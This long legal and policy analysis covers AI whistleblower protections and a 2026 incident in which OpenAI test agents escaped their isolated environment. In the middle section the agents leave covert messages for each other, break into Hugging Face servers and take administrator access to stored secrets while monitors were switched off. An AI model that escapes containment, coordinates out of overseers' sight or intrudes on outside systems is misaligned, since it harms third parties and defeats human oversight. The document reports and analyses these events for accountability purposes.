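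The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would require whistleblowers to reasonably believe that what they report is a vulnerability or violation, so a sincere but baseless fear would not be enough. This is slightly stricter than the standard Luskin gives in *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers*, that whistleblowers would only have to act in good faith.

### What counts as a substantial and specific danger

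The bill takes its standard for reportable dangers from the whistleblower law for federal employees, which judges have interpreted for decades, and extends it to national security dangers. Courts have not required a looming catastrophe, as Sayidali and colleagues point out, so the bill's threshold is well below SB 53's.

Bullock and Arnold think the AI bill would probably still not protect reports of vague or highly speculative future harms. Teresa Chambers lost her job as chief of the US Park Police after telling a newspaper that understaffing put the public at risk. In her case, a federal appeals court considered how likely, how imminent and how serious the harm was.

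The tester has a strong case on seriousness, and on timing if the company has set a release date. Likelihood is harder to show. The 12% failure rate measures how often the safeguards fail when a skilled person asks for help with a biological weapon, but not how many people will ask or could use the answers. If the model has 100 million users and one in 10 million makes ten serious, independent attempts, about seven of those ten people would get at least one dangerous answer. The managers could reply that none of the seven could build a weapon. Even so, the tester has measured a failure in a particular model's safeguards, which is much more specific than a general fear of AI.

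The words "failure to appropriately respond" are a bigger problem. AIWI and the Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment, a think tank, recommend deleting them in an analysis of the bill. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, argue that whistleblowers would have to show both that the danger existed and that the response was inadequate, and that a company could cite any response, even a cosmetic one, as a defence.

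This somewhat overstates the burden, because the tester would need only a reasonable belief that the response was inappropriate. That would be easy to show if the managers ignored the 12 answers. If they discussed the result for a week, tightened account monitoring and approved the release, a judge would have to decide whether a reasonable tester could still consider the response inappropriate. The bill doesn't define an appropriate response, so the tester would again have to argue over how good the safeguards must be.

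The wording could also leave early reports unprotected. If the tester tells a supervisor about the 12 answers on the afternoon of the test, the company has not yet had time to respond badly. If it fired the tester the next morning, it could argue that there had not yet been any failure for the tester to report.

### New York's law

New York already has a danger standard without this complication. Section 740 of its Labor Law protects employees, former employees and individual contractors in every industry when they report an activity, policy or practice that they reasonably believe poses a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. Most other states protect only reports of legal violations, according to Sayidali and colleagues.

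In New York, an employee must usually try to alert a supervisor and give the company a reasonable chance to fix the problem before going to a public body. Exceptions include cases where the danger is imminent and serious, and cases where supervisors already know about the problem and will not correct it. The tester's managers know about the 12 answers and have approved the release, so the last exception should apply.

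A tester in a developer's New York office would have a simpler case than under the federal bill, because the definition would not include the managers' response. The same tester in San Francisco would have to meet SB 53's higher threshold for harm or point to a breach of law. A federal statute would make protection depend less on where a person works.

### Remedies and contracts

Under the bill, an employee who suffered retaliation would complain to the Secretary of Labor. If the Secretary made no final decision within 180 days, the employee could sue in federal court and ask for a jury. The burden of proof would work as it does under SB 53.

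An employee who won would get the job back, twice the lost pay with interest, and compensation that includes legal costs. SB 53 doesn't mention back pay. The bill allows several years for a lawsuit, but the employee must first complain to the Labor Department, under procedures taken from an aviation whistleblower law with a 90-day deadline. An employee who took four months to find a lawyer might be too late unless Congress clarifies the point.

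It is unclear whether the doubled pay would include equity. Gitau and colleagues cite self-reported median pay of about $557,000 a year for engineers at Anthropic, with 44% to 57% of it in equity. If a court counted only cash, doubling a year's pay would yield roughly $480,000 to $620,000, about as much as the engineer's total lost pay for that year. That amount would not make up for losing several years of unvested shares that had risen in value.

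No contract could waive an employee's rights under the bill, and a company could not require the employee to go through arbitration before seeking relief. These rules would apply to exit agreements like those OpenAI used before 2024. But an employee who didn't know such an agreement was unenforceable might still stay silent.

### What the bill would cost companies

Bullock and Arnold argue that the bill would place little burden on companies because it would require no tests or paperwork and would not delay any release. A company would only have to refrain from punishing people who lawfully reported a problem. They also think that allowing reports of danger to go only to officials and people inside the company is a sensible way to protect trade secrets.

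Law-abiding companies would still bear some burden. A manager who dismissed a poor performer soon after they reported a danger might have to justify the decision to a jury. Companies would probably keep more careful records, and might sometimes keep an employee they had good reason to dismiss. Both burdens seem small compared with delaying a major model.

The bill has many public supporters. *Senators Coons, Grassley introduce AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Office of Senator Chris Coons, 2025) lists six organisations that endorsed it and names Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Ted Lieu as sponsors of the House version. *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Senate Judiciary Committee) reports that 22 groups wrote to the chair of the committee handling the bill to support it. Most signatories were advocacy and whistleblower organisations, and none was a frontier developer.

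Published opposition is hard to find. Bullock and Arnold saw no substantial resistance from industry in June 2025, though they warned it might come later. The trade groups that called SB 53's danger standard subjective could make the same complaint about the federal standard, which has a lower threshold and covers more people.

### The changes AIWI wants

AIWI supports the bill but wants it to cover more people and more kinds of reports. Gitau and colleagues propose protecting anyone who has access to a company's non-public AI system under a written agreement. This would cover staff at external evaluators, who are often neither employees nor contractors of the developer because they test models through unpaid partnerships. The change would matter for safeguards because an evaluator might see that a company had published only its best test results. Gitau and colleagues also recommend protecting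 people who report breaches of state AI laws, such as SB 53, and people who help a colleague make a report.

Other proposals would make retaliation harder to hide. One, borrowed from a California law, would treat punishing an employee within 90 days of a report as retaliation unless the company proved otherwise. Sayidali and colleagues describe a case where this presumption might have mattered. In January 2026, OpenAI fired a safety executive within weeks of the executive objecting to a product launch and raising child-safety concerns. OpenAI said the dismissal was for sexual discrimination against a male employee and was unrelated to those concerns. The executive denies the accusation. The presumption would have required OpenAI to produce its evidence, though it would not have settled who was right.

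The bill has no fine for retaliation. AIWI and its partner want to add a fine of up to 1% of worldwide annual revenue, which would be up to $100 million for a company with revenue of $10 billion. They also want criminal penalties for individuals who knowingly retaliate, a ban on contracts that discourage reports, and a power for courts to stop retaliation while a case continues. Under their proposal, workers whose visas depend on their employer would get temporary permission to stay.

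The most contentious proposal would protect disclosures to the public if other channels had failed or would be futile, or if the danger was imminent and serious. Federal employees can already have protection when they speak to the press, although Gitau and colleagues call the proposal unprecedented in the United States. The AI bill takes its danger standard from the law that covers federal employees, but does not include that law's protection for speaking to the press.

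### Progress in Congress

PolicySoup's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* page still listed the bill as in committee in July 2026. The bill will lapse unless Congress passes it before the current session ends in early January 2027. An earlier proposal, Senator Ed Markey's AI Civil Rights Act, also included some protection for whistleblowers, but Hansen, a reporter for the news site MeriTalk, noted that it never left committee.

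In June 2026, Grassley and Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, a faster route because Congress treats that bill as essential to pass. The original bill already covers independent contractors, so any difference must be narrower than Sayidali and colleagues suggest when they say the amendment improves on it by covering contractors.

The Congressional Record (2026) lists the amendment among more than 500 that senators submitted on 24 June. It "was ordered to lie on the table", which means senators could take it up later but had not debated it. There is no sign that the Senate had adopted it by early December.

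Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan included whistleblower protection in a much larger discussion draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026). It would protect reports of federal violations and, by reference to the law for government employees, reports of substantial and specific danger. That standard avoids the "failure to appropriately respond" wording, though a company might argue that a rule written for government staff does not fit private employees. For three years, the draft would also block state laws that specifically regulate model development. This could override parts of SB 53 but would leave New York's general whistleblower law in place.

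### Who would act on a report

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act does not name an office to receive reports or require anyone to investigate them. The tester could write to the Attorney General, who could pursue fraud or another crime but has no general power to make a company improve safeguards it has described honestly. A member of Congress could question the company's executives in public, which might embarrass them into delaying the release but would not oblige them to.

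Some federal agencies are gaining relevant expertise. Tech Policy Press' *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) describes an executive order that asks developers to submit models for government review before releasing them to "trusted partners". The order directs officials, including the heads of the National Security Agency and the federal cybersecurity agency, to develop a classified process for assessing models. People doing that work could probably judge the 12 answers better than a prosecutor. But the reviews are voluntary, so these reviewers might not have access to the model.

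The Labor Department might also have to consider the safeguards, but only in a dispute about retaliation. To decide whether the tester's belief was reasonable, officials might examine how the managers responded to the 12 answers. The department could order the company to reinstate the tester, but not to strengthen its filter.

The Obernolte-Trahan draft would make a report more useful. Licensed outside auditors would assess whether large developers' safeguards were adequate, and the director of the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation could order an extra audit when risks changed significantly. The tester's report could give the director a reason to order one. Under the draft's standard, a model's expected benefits must outweigh its catastrophic risk, and the managers would no doubt argue that a model useful to millions of people easily meets it.

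If the auditors disagreed, they would recommend corrections. The company would have to tell the director what it planned to do, and the auditors would give a signed opinion on whether that was enough. The draft sets fines of up to $1 million a day for breaching audit duties, such as the duties to give auditors access and to report honestly, but not for rejecting the auditors' advice.

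## The 2026 OpenAI agent attacks and California's lawsuit

In July 2026, AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models broke into the systems of the AI hosting company Hugging Face without any person telling them to. In November, California's Attorney General sued OpenAI over the attack. The Attorney General also receives employees' reports under SB 53, so the case gives some idea of what such a report could achieve. Two OpenAI employees had warned executives months earlier that the company was not monitoring its tests properly. But the attack came to light because Hugging Face noticed it, and the public learned of the warnings only afterwards.

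### How the attack came to light

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the company was testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks in an environment that was supposed to keep them off the internet. Agents that could not solve the test problems got online and looked for answers on other companies' systems. They had also found a way to leave each other messages, so agents that should have worked alone shared discoveries and divided up the work.

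The attack on Hugging Face began around 11 July and lasted about two and a half days. The agents ran their own code on 41 of the company's servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026). Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and on 16 July published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), which attributed the attack to an autonomous system of AI agents. Hugging Face had contacted the FBI before OpenAI realised that its own models were responsible, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

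OpenAI and the state give different accounts of how OpenAI learned of the attack. OpenAI writes that its security monitoring flagged unusual activity on 19 July and that its investigators connected this to Hugging Face the next day. It then notified Hugging Face and announced its involvement on 21 July. The state's complaint says that OpenAI claims to have learned of its loss of control only after Hugging Face informed it of the attack. OpenAI's monitoring eventually worked only in the first account, but in both accounts the attack had ended days before OpenAI knew about it.

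People at OpenAI had seen signs of trouble well before that. In late May, an internal team noticed agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, which responders traced to the agents' message board, but on-call staff decided the test could continue. In early July, the agents' activity knocked out an internal service. The security team opened an incident on 5 July, closed some of the gaps and rebuilt the service, and the tests resumed. By 8 July, the agents were back online. According to OpenAI, the leaders handling the incident did not know about the message board or understand its significance.

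OpenAI asked the research groups METR and Redwood Research to analyse the models' behaviour, but only from 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Those dates include the attack but not the late-May sighting or the June alert, so their analysis could not cover how staff had handled either one. The public knows about both because OpenAI described them in its technical report.

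### The later incidents

More incidents emerged over the following months, many from OpenAI's review of what its agents had done in earlier tests. The agents had also got into a customer's environment at the cloud company Modal Labs and a user's account on another service. On 19 July they gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's own cloud systems, where they could read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys.

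A New York Times investigation found that by late September OpenAI's systems had broken into organisations, or tried to, in about a dozen incidents, including attacks on US government agency websites. 凤凰网's *OpenAI员工早前警告AI模型失控被无视，模型突破测试环境攻击Hugging Face等机构* (2026) summarises the investigation in Chinese. The same month, OpenAI disclosed that new safeguards had failed to keep its latest model off the internet, and that a review had found earlier unauthorised access that nobody had noticed. It paused training of its most advanced models and decided not to release one of them, GPT-6.1 Astra.

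None of these accounts credits an employee's report with revealing an incident, partly because of the kind of failure involved. If nobody noticed an agent going online, no employee could have reported it, so better monitoring had to come first.

### What employees had told executives

The clearest evidence of a warning comes from the same Times investigation, part of which appears in Business Standard's *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026). Months before the attack, two employees emailed top executives that OpenAI was not appropriately monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives answered that the tests had to move as quickly as possible to release the models on time. The Times saw these messages. The employees said OpenAI added no security measures in response to their warning.

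According to 凤凰网, staff had been raising concerns about testing for months, and had also asked whether the software OpenAI used for everyday security work had vulnerabilities. Two employees said the company either ignored such questions or acted too slowly. OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the company takes every security report seriously and has internal channels for raising problems, but acknowledged that it needed to improve its security practices faster.

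Internal channels do little to solve the problem here, because the emails had already reached people with the power to act. Much like the hypothetical tester, the two employees described a weakness, and executives who understood the warning put the release date first.

The warning also seems to have identified the right weakness. OpenAI had automated monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but it did not run them on the tests that led to the attack. It later estimated that its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face, though this may be generous because OpenAI had improved the system with hindsight. In a separate check, the instructions and controls that OpenAI uses for its public chatbot could cut the models' tendency to compromise outside systems more than a hundredfold. OpenAI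 therefore already had useful safeguards but left them off. It says this was because such tests are meant to show what a model can do without them.

In the executives' defense, the full emails are not public, so outsiders cannot tell whether they referred to these particular tests or complained more generally. Executives may also have heard many similar warnings. Reuters' *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years* (2026) reported that some staff had raised concerns about security practices even before ChatGPT came out in late 2022. This could mean that OpenAI neglected security for years or, also worryingly, that warnings were so common that managers could no longer tell which were urgent.

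Outside researchers, who could prove a flaw by using it, did somewhat better than the two employees, who could only predict that poor monitoring would end badly. In July, the security firm Hacktron told OpenAI that it had found a way into the company's systems. OpenAI's head of information security first disparaged the lengths the researchers had gone to, then apologised, and the company paid them $6,500. Another researcher's report sat in OpenAI's official bug-reporting programme until he contacted friends at the company and the head of security directly. OpenAI then fixed the flaw.

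The late-May sighting was a different kind of failure because the information did not reach the people who ran the July response, though OpenAI does not describe anyone suppressing it. The team that saw the agents misbehaving may never have thought it had a concern to report. OpenAI has since promised clearer rules on when staff must escalate a problem and who can stop a test. For the most severe alerts, responders must now pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

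The published accounts do not mention that any employee reported these problems to a state or federal authority before the attack. Reports under SB 53 are confidential, so an employee may have made one without it becoming public.

### The state's allegations

California Attorney General Rob Bonta filed the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November 2026. It accuses OpenAI of knowingly developing advanced models without adequate safeguards or monitoring, and blames a culture that put growth and speed ahead of safety. No court has ruled on these allegations.

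The complaint alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs in the weeks before the attack that its agents had escaped and were misusing other companies' resources. OpenAI has conceded much of this. Its technical report, as Sabin quotes it, says some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", and the company's own summary, published the same day, replaces "could" with "should". How much OpenAI knew remains in dispute. On 27 June staff saw the activity and misjudged it, which is worse than missing it but does not show that they knew an attack was likely. The emails to executives would help the state more here, because they suggest that senior people had heard about the weakness and chosen to go ahead.

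The complaint also alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies and kept testing despite evidence that its safeguards could not contain the models. The complaint's opening summary does not name the policies. OpenAI had a response plan for AI safety incidents, and now says it is strengthening both the plan and "how we put it into practice". That could mean that staff broke clear rules, or that the rules were too vague for any action to clearly violate them.

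The state alleges that OpenAI misled the public by saying it monitored its models robustly and tested them in secure environments. Whether those assurances were misleading will depend largely on their exact wording. Before the attack, OpenAI was monitoring many of its training runs and most internal use of its coding agents, so a statement that it monitored models extensively might have been accurate, but one that it monitored its most dangerous tests would not have been.

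According to the complaint, OpenAI "recently admitted" to the Attorney General's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Katz (2026), in *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*, described this as agents escaping containment more than 80 times. The complaint's wording is looser, and could cover anything from a break-in at another company to an agent briefly reaching a forbidden website. This could explain why the figure is so much higher than the dozen or so incidents known in September. The gap could also mean that the public has heard about only a small share of the serious incidents.

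Finally, the state alleges that OpenAI obstructed its investigation. In response to subpoenas, OpenAI allegedly supplied public information, blog posts and redacted copies of "a few dozen external communications". *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) highlights the allegation that the company withheld details of "the full universe of incidents" it knew about. If those communications were all with outsiders, the state received little or no record of what staff had said to one another.

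Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that Pusateri said the lawsuit appeared to single out OpenAI for a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. He pointed to the technical and independent reports, the stronger safeguards and a new framework for identifying when agents depart from instructions. He also said OpenAI had engaged constructively with the Attorney General's office and would continue to do so. His statement to Boone did not directly address the claim about subpoenas.

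The point about other companies is partly fair, since Google, Meta and Anthropic have also disclosed that their models attacked outside systems. Daniel Kokotajlo, the former OpenAI researcher who helped organise the 2024 right-to-warn letter, told the Times that OpenAI's safeguards seemed very poor but that its rivals were not much better. OpenAI's safeguards still failed, however, and it had the most known cases. OpenAI was also open about the attack, but not completely. It published much more than the law required about Hugging Face, but the figure of more than 80 became public through the state's complaint.

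### Why the state relied on older laws

The title page of the complaint cites two laws. One is California's unfair competition law, which covers unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices. The other is on public nuisance and lets the state act against conduct that endangers the community. The title page does not cite SB 53, and Boone's and Johnson's reports of the suit do not mention it. SB 53 could still matter indirectly, because a business practice that breaks another statute can count as unlawful under the unfair competition law.

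Neither the title page nor those reports explain the choice, but SB 53 would have been a poor fit. State officials had already said the Hugging Face attack fell below the law's threshold for incident reporting. SB 53's rules on misleading statements concern catastrophic risk, and the known harm to Hugging Face appears far below that level. The alleged policy breaches would violate SB 53 only if the policies were part of OpenAI's published safety framework.

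The remedies also differ. OpenAI would hardly notice SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million. Under the older laws, Bonta is asking a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from those practices. If he wins, a court will in effect have to decide which safeguards for testing are adequate. That decision would come more than four months after the attack at the earliest, and probably much later.

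The lawsuit might also help future whistleblowers. If testing a dangerous model without proper monitoring is an unfair business practice or a public nuisance, any employee can report it as a violation under section 1102.5 of the Labor Code without predicting 50 casualties. The tester with the 12 dangerous answers might also have a violation to report under the same argument. But an employee who relied on the state's theory before a court accepted it would be taking a considerable risk.

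### What a protected report could have added

In late May, about six weeks before the attack, the team that saw the agents online could have told the Attorney General that the models were getting around the company's restrictions. SB 53 lists evading a developer's control as one of its dangers, but the team would also have needed reasonable cause to fear a catastrophe large enough to meet the law's threshold, and the agents had done little visible damage by then. An official without technical staff might well have filed the report and waited, and SB 53 would not have allowed the office to stop the tests anyway.

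After the June alert, a lawyer would have struggled to understand the report, question the company and persuade a judge in the two weeks that were left. Whoever saw the alert could have done more good by telling the leaders who took charge on 5 July that the agents had a message board. Doing so required good escalation rules rather than legal protection.

The two employees' emails are the better argument for letting employees report concerns outside the company. Executives had heard the concern and decided to continue, so repeating it internally would probably have achieved little. A regulator with technical experts and the power to require monitoring might have intervened, since OpenAI already had suitable monitors. California's Attorney General could investigate and sue, but no rule required OpenAI to switch those monitors on. The office could have asked OpenAI whether it monitored all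 its cyberattack tests, and having to answer in writing might have led the company to fix the problem first.

An insider could have helped the state most after the attack on Hugging Face. Bonta's office was trying to learn how many incidents there had been, what executives knew and which policies the company had broken. An employee could have told the office that the emails existed, who had received them, and who had decided on 27 June to let the test continue. Investigators could then have demanded specific documents instead of making broad requests and receiving blog posts. This might have shown sooner whether OpenAI was still running other tests without adequate monitoring. Other states could have used the same information. Alabama had sent OpenAI a subpoena by late August, and several attorneys general had asked the company to preserve documents.

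Some employees spoke to the New York Times, which reported that they were not authorised to speak publicly. SB 53 does not protect disclosures to the press. Times readers learned in September that executives had received a warning, but in November the state was still complaining that OpenAI would not give it the facts. According to Korbak, Wang and Balesni's open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers between September and November, including two who had worked on the Hugging Face investigation.

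## OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in 2026

By 1 October 2026, OpenAI had fired three members of its safety staff: Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak and Balesni had worked on OpenAI's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR, one of the outside groups that examined the attack. OpenAI says the three mishandled sensitive information, but they say they acted within the scope of their jobs and the company's norms. Much of the dispute concerns conversations with outside safety organisations, and no known US law protects employees who have such conversations.

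### The order of events

The Wall Street Journal broke the news of the dismissals on 1 October. OpenAI said the same day that the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026) also reported this explanation that day.

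On 8 October the three researchers published a four-page letter to the bodies that oversee safety at OpenAI, including the Safety Advisory Group. OpenAI responded on X on 9 October, saying it had parted ways with them "last week" after a "thorough investigation" found they had broken "clear policies" on sensitive information (CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026) reproduces the post). Chan's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI also spoke of a "breach of trust" and said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

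OpenAI told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct with a number of violations, but it did not describe any of them. It also did not link the firings to METR or the Hugging Face attack.

### Three people, three explanations

Korbak studied chain-of-thought monitorability, which is whether people can catch a model misbehaving by reading the reasoning it writes out before it answers. He says OpenAI's head of safety told him in a meeting that the company no longer trusted him, and that a security guard then took his badge and walked him out. He wrote that talking to METR was his job, but by his account, OpenAI told him aloud, and never in writing, that the problem was how he had communicated with METR.

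That answers only part of the accusation, because a company can appoint someone to talk to an evaluator and still forbid that person to share certain information. Korbak and colleagues add that the investigation was unprecedented, that OpenAI was writing its internal policies while the work went on, and that Korbak made every effort to follow them as they stood. OpenAI calls the policies clear. A dated copy of the rules would do much to settle the dispute, but neither side has published one.

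Balesni helped found Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models, before he joined OpenAI. He was working with other companies on commitments to keep models' reasoning readable. Korbak and colleagues write that he discussed this work with board members and top executives, kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them. He says OpenAI told him it had lost trust in him because he "was speaking too much to third party safety organizations" (quoted in Koch, 2026, *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*). Executives who supported the project may not have approved everything he said to outsiders during it.

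Wang was a programme manager who helped lead OpenAI's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. She says OpenAI told her she was dismissed for accessing an executive's email. According to Wang, the company had given her this access for recruiting, and its IT staff failed to remove it when she asked. Messages from both accounts appeared together in her inbox, and she says she opened a sensitive one by accident and told the executive within minutes. IT records could confirm most of this account, but not that she opened the message by accident.

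If these accounts are right, the reason OpenAI gave Wang for her dismissal had nothing to do with evaluators. A court might therefore judge her case quite differently from Korbak's, even though OpenAI announced one investigation and one explanation for all three dismissals.

### What may have leaked

More specific reports emerged later in October that OpenAI had checked the researchers' personal phones and found disappearing messages switched on in their chats with Ryan Greenblatt on Signal, an encrypted messaging app (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*). Greenblatt then worked at Redwood Research, which had analysed the Hugging Face attack at OpenAI's request. Sources differ slightly on what the researchers were suspected of leaking. *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (Free Press Journal, 2026) describes it as model designs,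 while Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, cites a Bloomberg report that some of the information concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure.

The three deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside the company. Korbak presumably means that he shared nothing without permission, because METR could hardly have investigated the attack without learning things the public did not know.

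Disappearing messages look suspicious even though many people use them routinely for privacy. They may also leave OpenAI unable to show what the researchers wrote and the researchers unable to show that it was harmless.

OpenAI staff had also heard a rumour that the three had leaked details for a 1 September article in The Information about a technique behind the Astra model and the security concerns it raised. Korbak and colleagues deny this and say the article undermined their efforts to get companies to agree on limits to designs that are hard to monitor. Another rumour concerned a shared board-level memo. They say OpenAI never raised it with them, so they had no chance to respond.

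Nobody has shown that the article, the Signal chats and the talks with METR involved the same information. But if the researchers did discuss model designs with outsiders, the trade secret would be hard to separate from the safety concern. The hypothetical tester can report 12 dangerous answers in 100 attempts without explaining how the model works, while someone who believes a new architecture makes a model's reasoning unreadable can hardly make the case without describing the architecture.

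OpenAI had a legitimate reason to be strict about leaks. Free Press Journal notes that the dismissals followed the arrest of an OpenAI engineer accused of bugging an executive meeting room. The arrest has no known connection to the three researchers and is not evidence that they leaked anything.

The public knows when OpenAI fired them, what work they did and what each side has said. The accounts of phone checks and Signal chats come from press reports. OpenAI has not publicly identified the information involved, its recipient or the rule that each person broke.

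### Whether the law protects talking to an evaluator

Nolan quotes Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, who wrote that California protects whistleblowers who go to the government, law enforcement or people inside their company. Bullock knew of no law that protects disclosures to a private safety organisation. He said he had no firm opinion on whether OpenAI was right to fire the three, because he did not know what they had shared or with whom.

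The text of SB 53 supports him. All three researchers probably counted as covered employees, given their duties. But section 1107.1, which FindLaw reproduces, protects reports only to certain government officials, to the employee's superiors and to covered colleagues who can look into or fix the problem. METR, a private nonprofit, is none of these.

Korbak's best reply would be that METR was investigating on OpenAI's behalf, so telling METR amounted to telling the company. The wording does not support this argument, because METR's staff had no authority over him and did not work for OpenAI. His case would be stronger if one of his managers had been on the same call or message thread, because he would then also have told a permitted recipient.

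He would also have to show that he disclosed a catastrophic danger or a violation of SB 53. Much of a technical contact's work is answering questions about logs and test settings, and those answers would usually disclose neither.

Section 1102.5, California's general whistleblower law, is better suited to someone whose job includes reporting problems, because it protects reports of legal violations even if making them is part of the employee's duties. SB 53 does not say this, though it does not exclude such reports. But section 1102.5 does not cover reports to private evaluators such as METR. The Attorney General sent OpenAI an investigative subpoena in the same week as the firings. If Korbak had given the state's investigators the facts he gave METR, and had reasonable cause to believe they revealed a violation, he would have had a claim.

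Section 1102.5 also forbids an employer from punishing an employee because it believes the employee may go to the authorities. That could matter if OpenAI fired Korbak because it feared that what METR learned would reach a regulator. None of the three has publicly alleged this, and it would be hard to prove without internal messages.

The Defend Trade Secrets Act protects whistleblowers who disclose information confidentially to officials or lawyers, but not to evaluators. The proposed federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act also leaves evaluators off its list of recipients, so it would not protect these disclosures either.

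A dismissed employee may also be able to sue for wrongful discharge if the dismissal violates a public policy found in a statute. SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. A lawyer might argue that this requirement means little if a company can fire the person who answers the third party's questions. OpenAI could reply that the law requires a description and not an outside assessment, and that legislators did not include evaluators among the people to whom employees can make protected disclosures. OpenAI's argument seems stronger on these facts. It would be weaker if a manager had ordered Korbak to mislead METR about a catastrophic risk and then fired him for refusing, but he has not said this happened.

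A more basic obstacle for the researchers is that employment in California is normally "at will", so a company can dismiss someone for a poor reason or none, but not for an illegal one. Even if Korbak proved that he followed every instruction about METR, he could still lose unless his contract limited the company's right to dismiss him or he could connect the dismissal to something the law protects.

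Bullock thinks the law probably should not protect disclosures of this kind. A good argument for his view is that an employee could otherwise send trade secrets to any group that called itself a safety organisation. The argument is weaker for an evaluator that the company invited in and can bind to secrecy. Legislators could protect truthful answers to such an evaluator, within the agreed scope of its work, without protecting private chats with a researcher elsewhere. On Korbak's account, such a rule would have covered him.

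### What each side would have to prove

The researchers would be in a stronger position if one of them had also made a protected report inside OpenAI, for example if Balesni had told a superior that a planned model would be so hard to monitor that it posed a catastrophic danger. The joint letter describes discussions with executives about monitorability but does not mention such a report.

If Balesni showed that his belief was reasonable and that the report contributed to his dismissal, OpenAI would have to prove that it would have fired him for mishandling information anyway. Useful evidence would include the policy in force at the time, the investigation's findings and how OpenAI treated other employees who had done the same thing. His case would be much weaker if OpenAI was already investigating him before he made the report.

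The Signal chats could help either side. OpenAI would struggle to prove a leak using messages that no longer exist. But if it had a rule against using disappearing messages for work, it might only need to prove that he used them.

Suppose the tester emails a manager that the 12 dangerous answers reveal a catastrophic danger, then forwards the email to METR, and the company fires the tester the following week. The law protects the email to the manager if the tester's belief is reasonable, but it doesn't protect forwarding it. The company would say that it objected only to the forwarding, and would have to convince a court that it would have fired the tester for contacting METR even without the complaint to the manager. If the tester had gone only to METR, the company would not have to prove this, because the tester would have made no protected complaint.

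### The January dismissal

Nine months earlier, OpenAI had fired another safety employee, an executive who had opposed a planned "adult mode" for ChatGPT. According to *OpenAI Recklessness Shows Need for State AI Laws* (2026), a press release from the advocacy group Demand Progress, she warned that the mode would harm users and that the company's safeguards against child exploitation were not effective enough. OpenAI dismissed her in January, within weeks of her objections, and The Wall Street Journal reported the dismissal on 10 February. The company said she had discriminated against a male employee on the basis of sex, which she denies.

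Like the tester, she had criticised particular safeguards as inadequate, and she appears to have done so inside the company, where the law protects reports. The subject of her criticism would make that protection harder to claim. Harm to users of an adult chatbot would probably not meet SB 53's threshold for a catastrophe. Under section 1102.5, she would need reasonable cause to believe that the company was breaking a law. Weak safeguards against child exploitation might give her that cause, depending on what she knew and said.

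She would still have to link her objections to her dismissal. The timing is suspicious, but on its own it is weak evidence. If 200 people at a company objected to a product launch over a year, and the company dismissed 5% of its staff annually for unrelated reasons, one or two of the 200 would lose their jobs within eight weeks of objecting by chance alone (200 × 5% × 8/52 ≈ 1.5). The public would probably hear only about those one or two.

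OpenAI's explanation and hers could also both be partly true. A company might receive a real discrimination complaint against an executive and pursue it more eagerly because she had become inconvenient. A court could look at when the male employee complained, who made the decision, whether those people knew of her objections, and how OpenAI had treated others who faced similar accusations. Almost all of this evidence is in confidential personnel files. Sayidali and colleagues, who campaign for stronger protection, concede that almost no one can prove the firing was retaliation. They argue that this alone sends a message to the remaining employees.

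OpenAI has good reason not to publish such files, since they may identify the person who complained. But outsiders can't tell from its silence whether the accusation is sound or invented. OpenAI might also be able to justify the January dismissal but not those in October, or the reverse.

AIWI's proposed 90-day presumption of retaliation might have helped the executive, but it would not help an employee who disclosed information only to METR, because that disclosure would not be a protected report and so would not start the 90 days.

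### Whether other employees have become more cautious

Korbak and colleagues write that the firings have made former colleagues "afraid to speak" and unsure which contacts with outsiders OpenAI still allows. Wang warned on social media that anyone who raised concerns or worked closely with outside safety groups could be fired next. These are serious claims from people who knew the safety staff well, but all three had just lost their jobs and no longer worked inside the company.

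However, OpenAI's employees had not all fallen silent. Forlini found that employees were arguing about the firings inside the company. The July letter on pacing AI development also had 394 signatures from OpenAI employees, but they signed it before the dismissals, and signing a joint letter carries less risk than telling an evaluator which of the company's safeguards fail.

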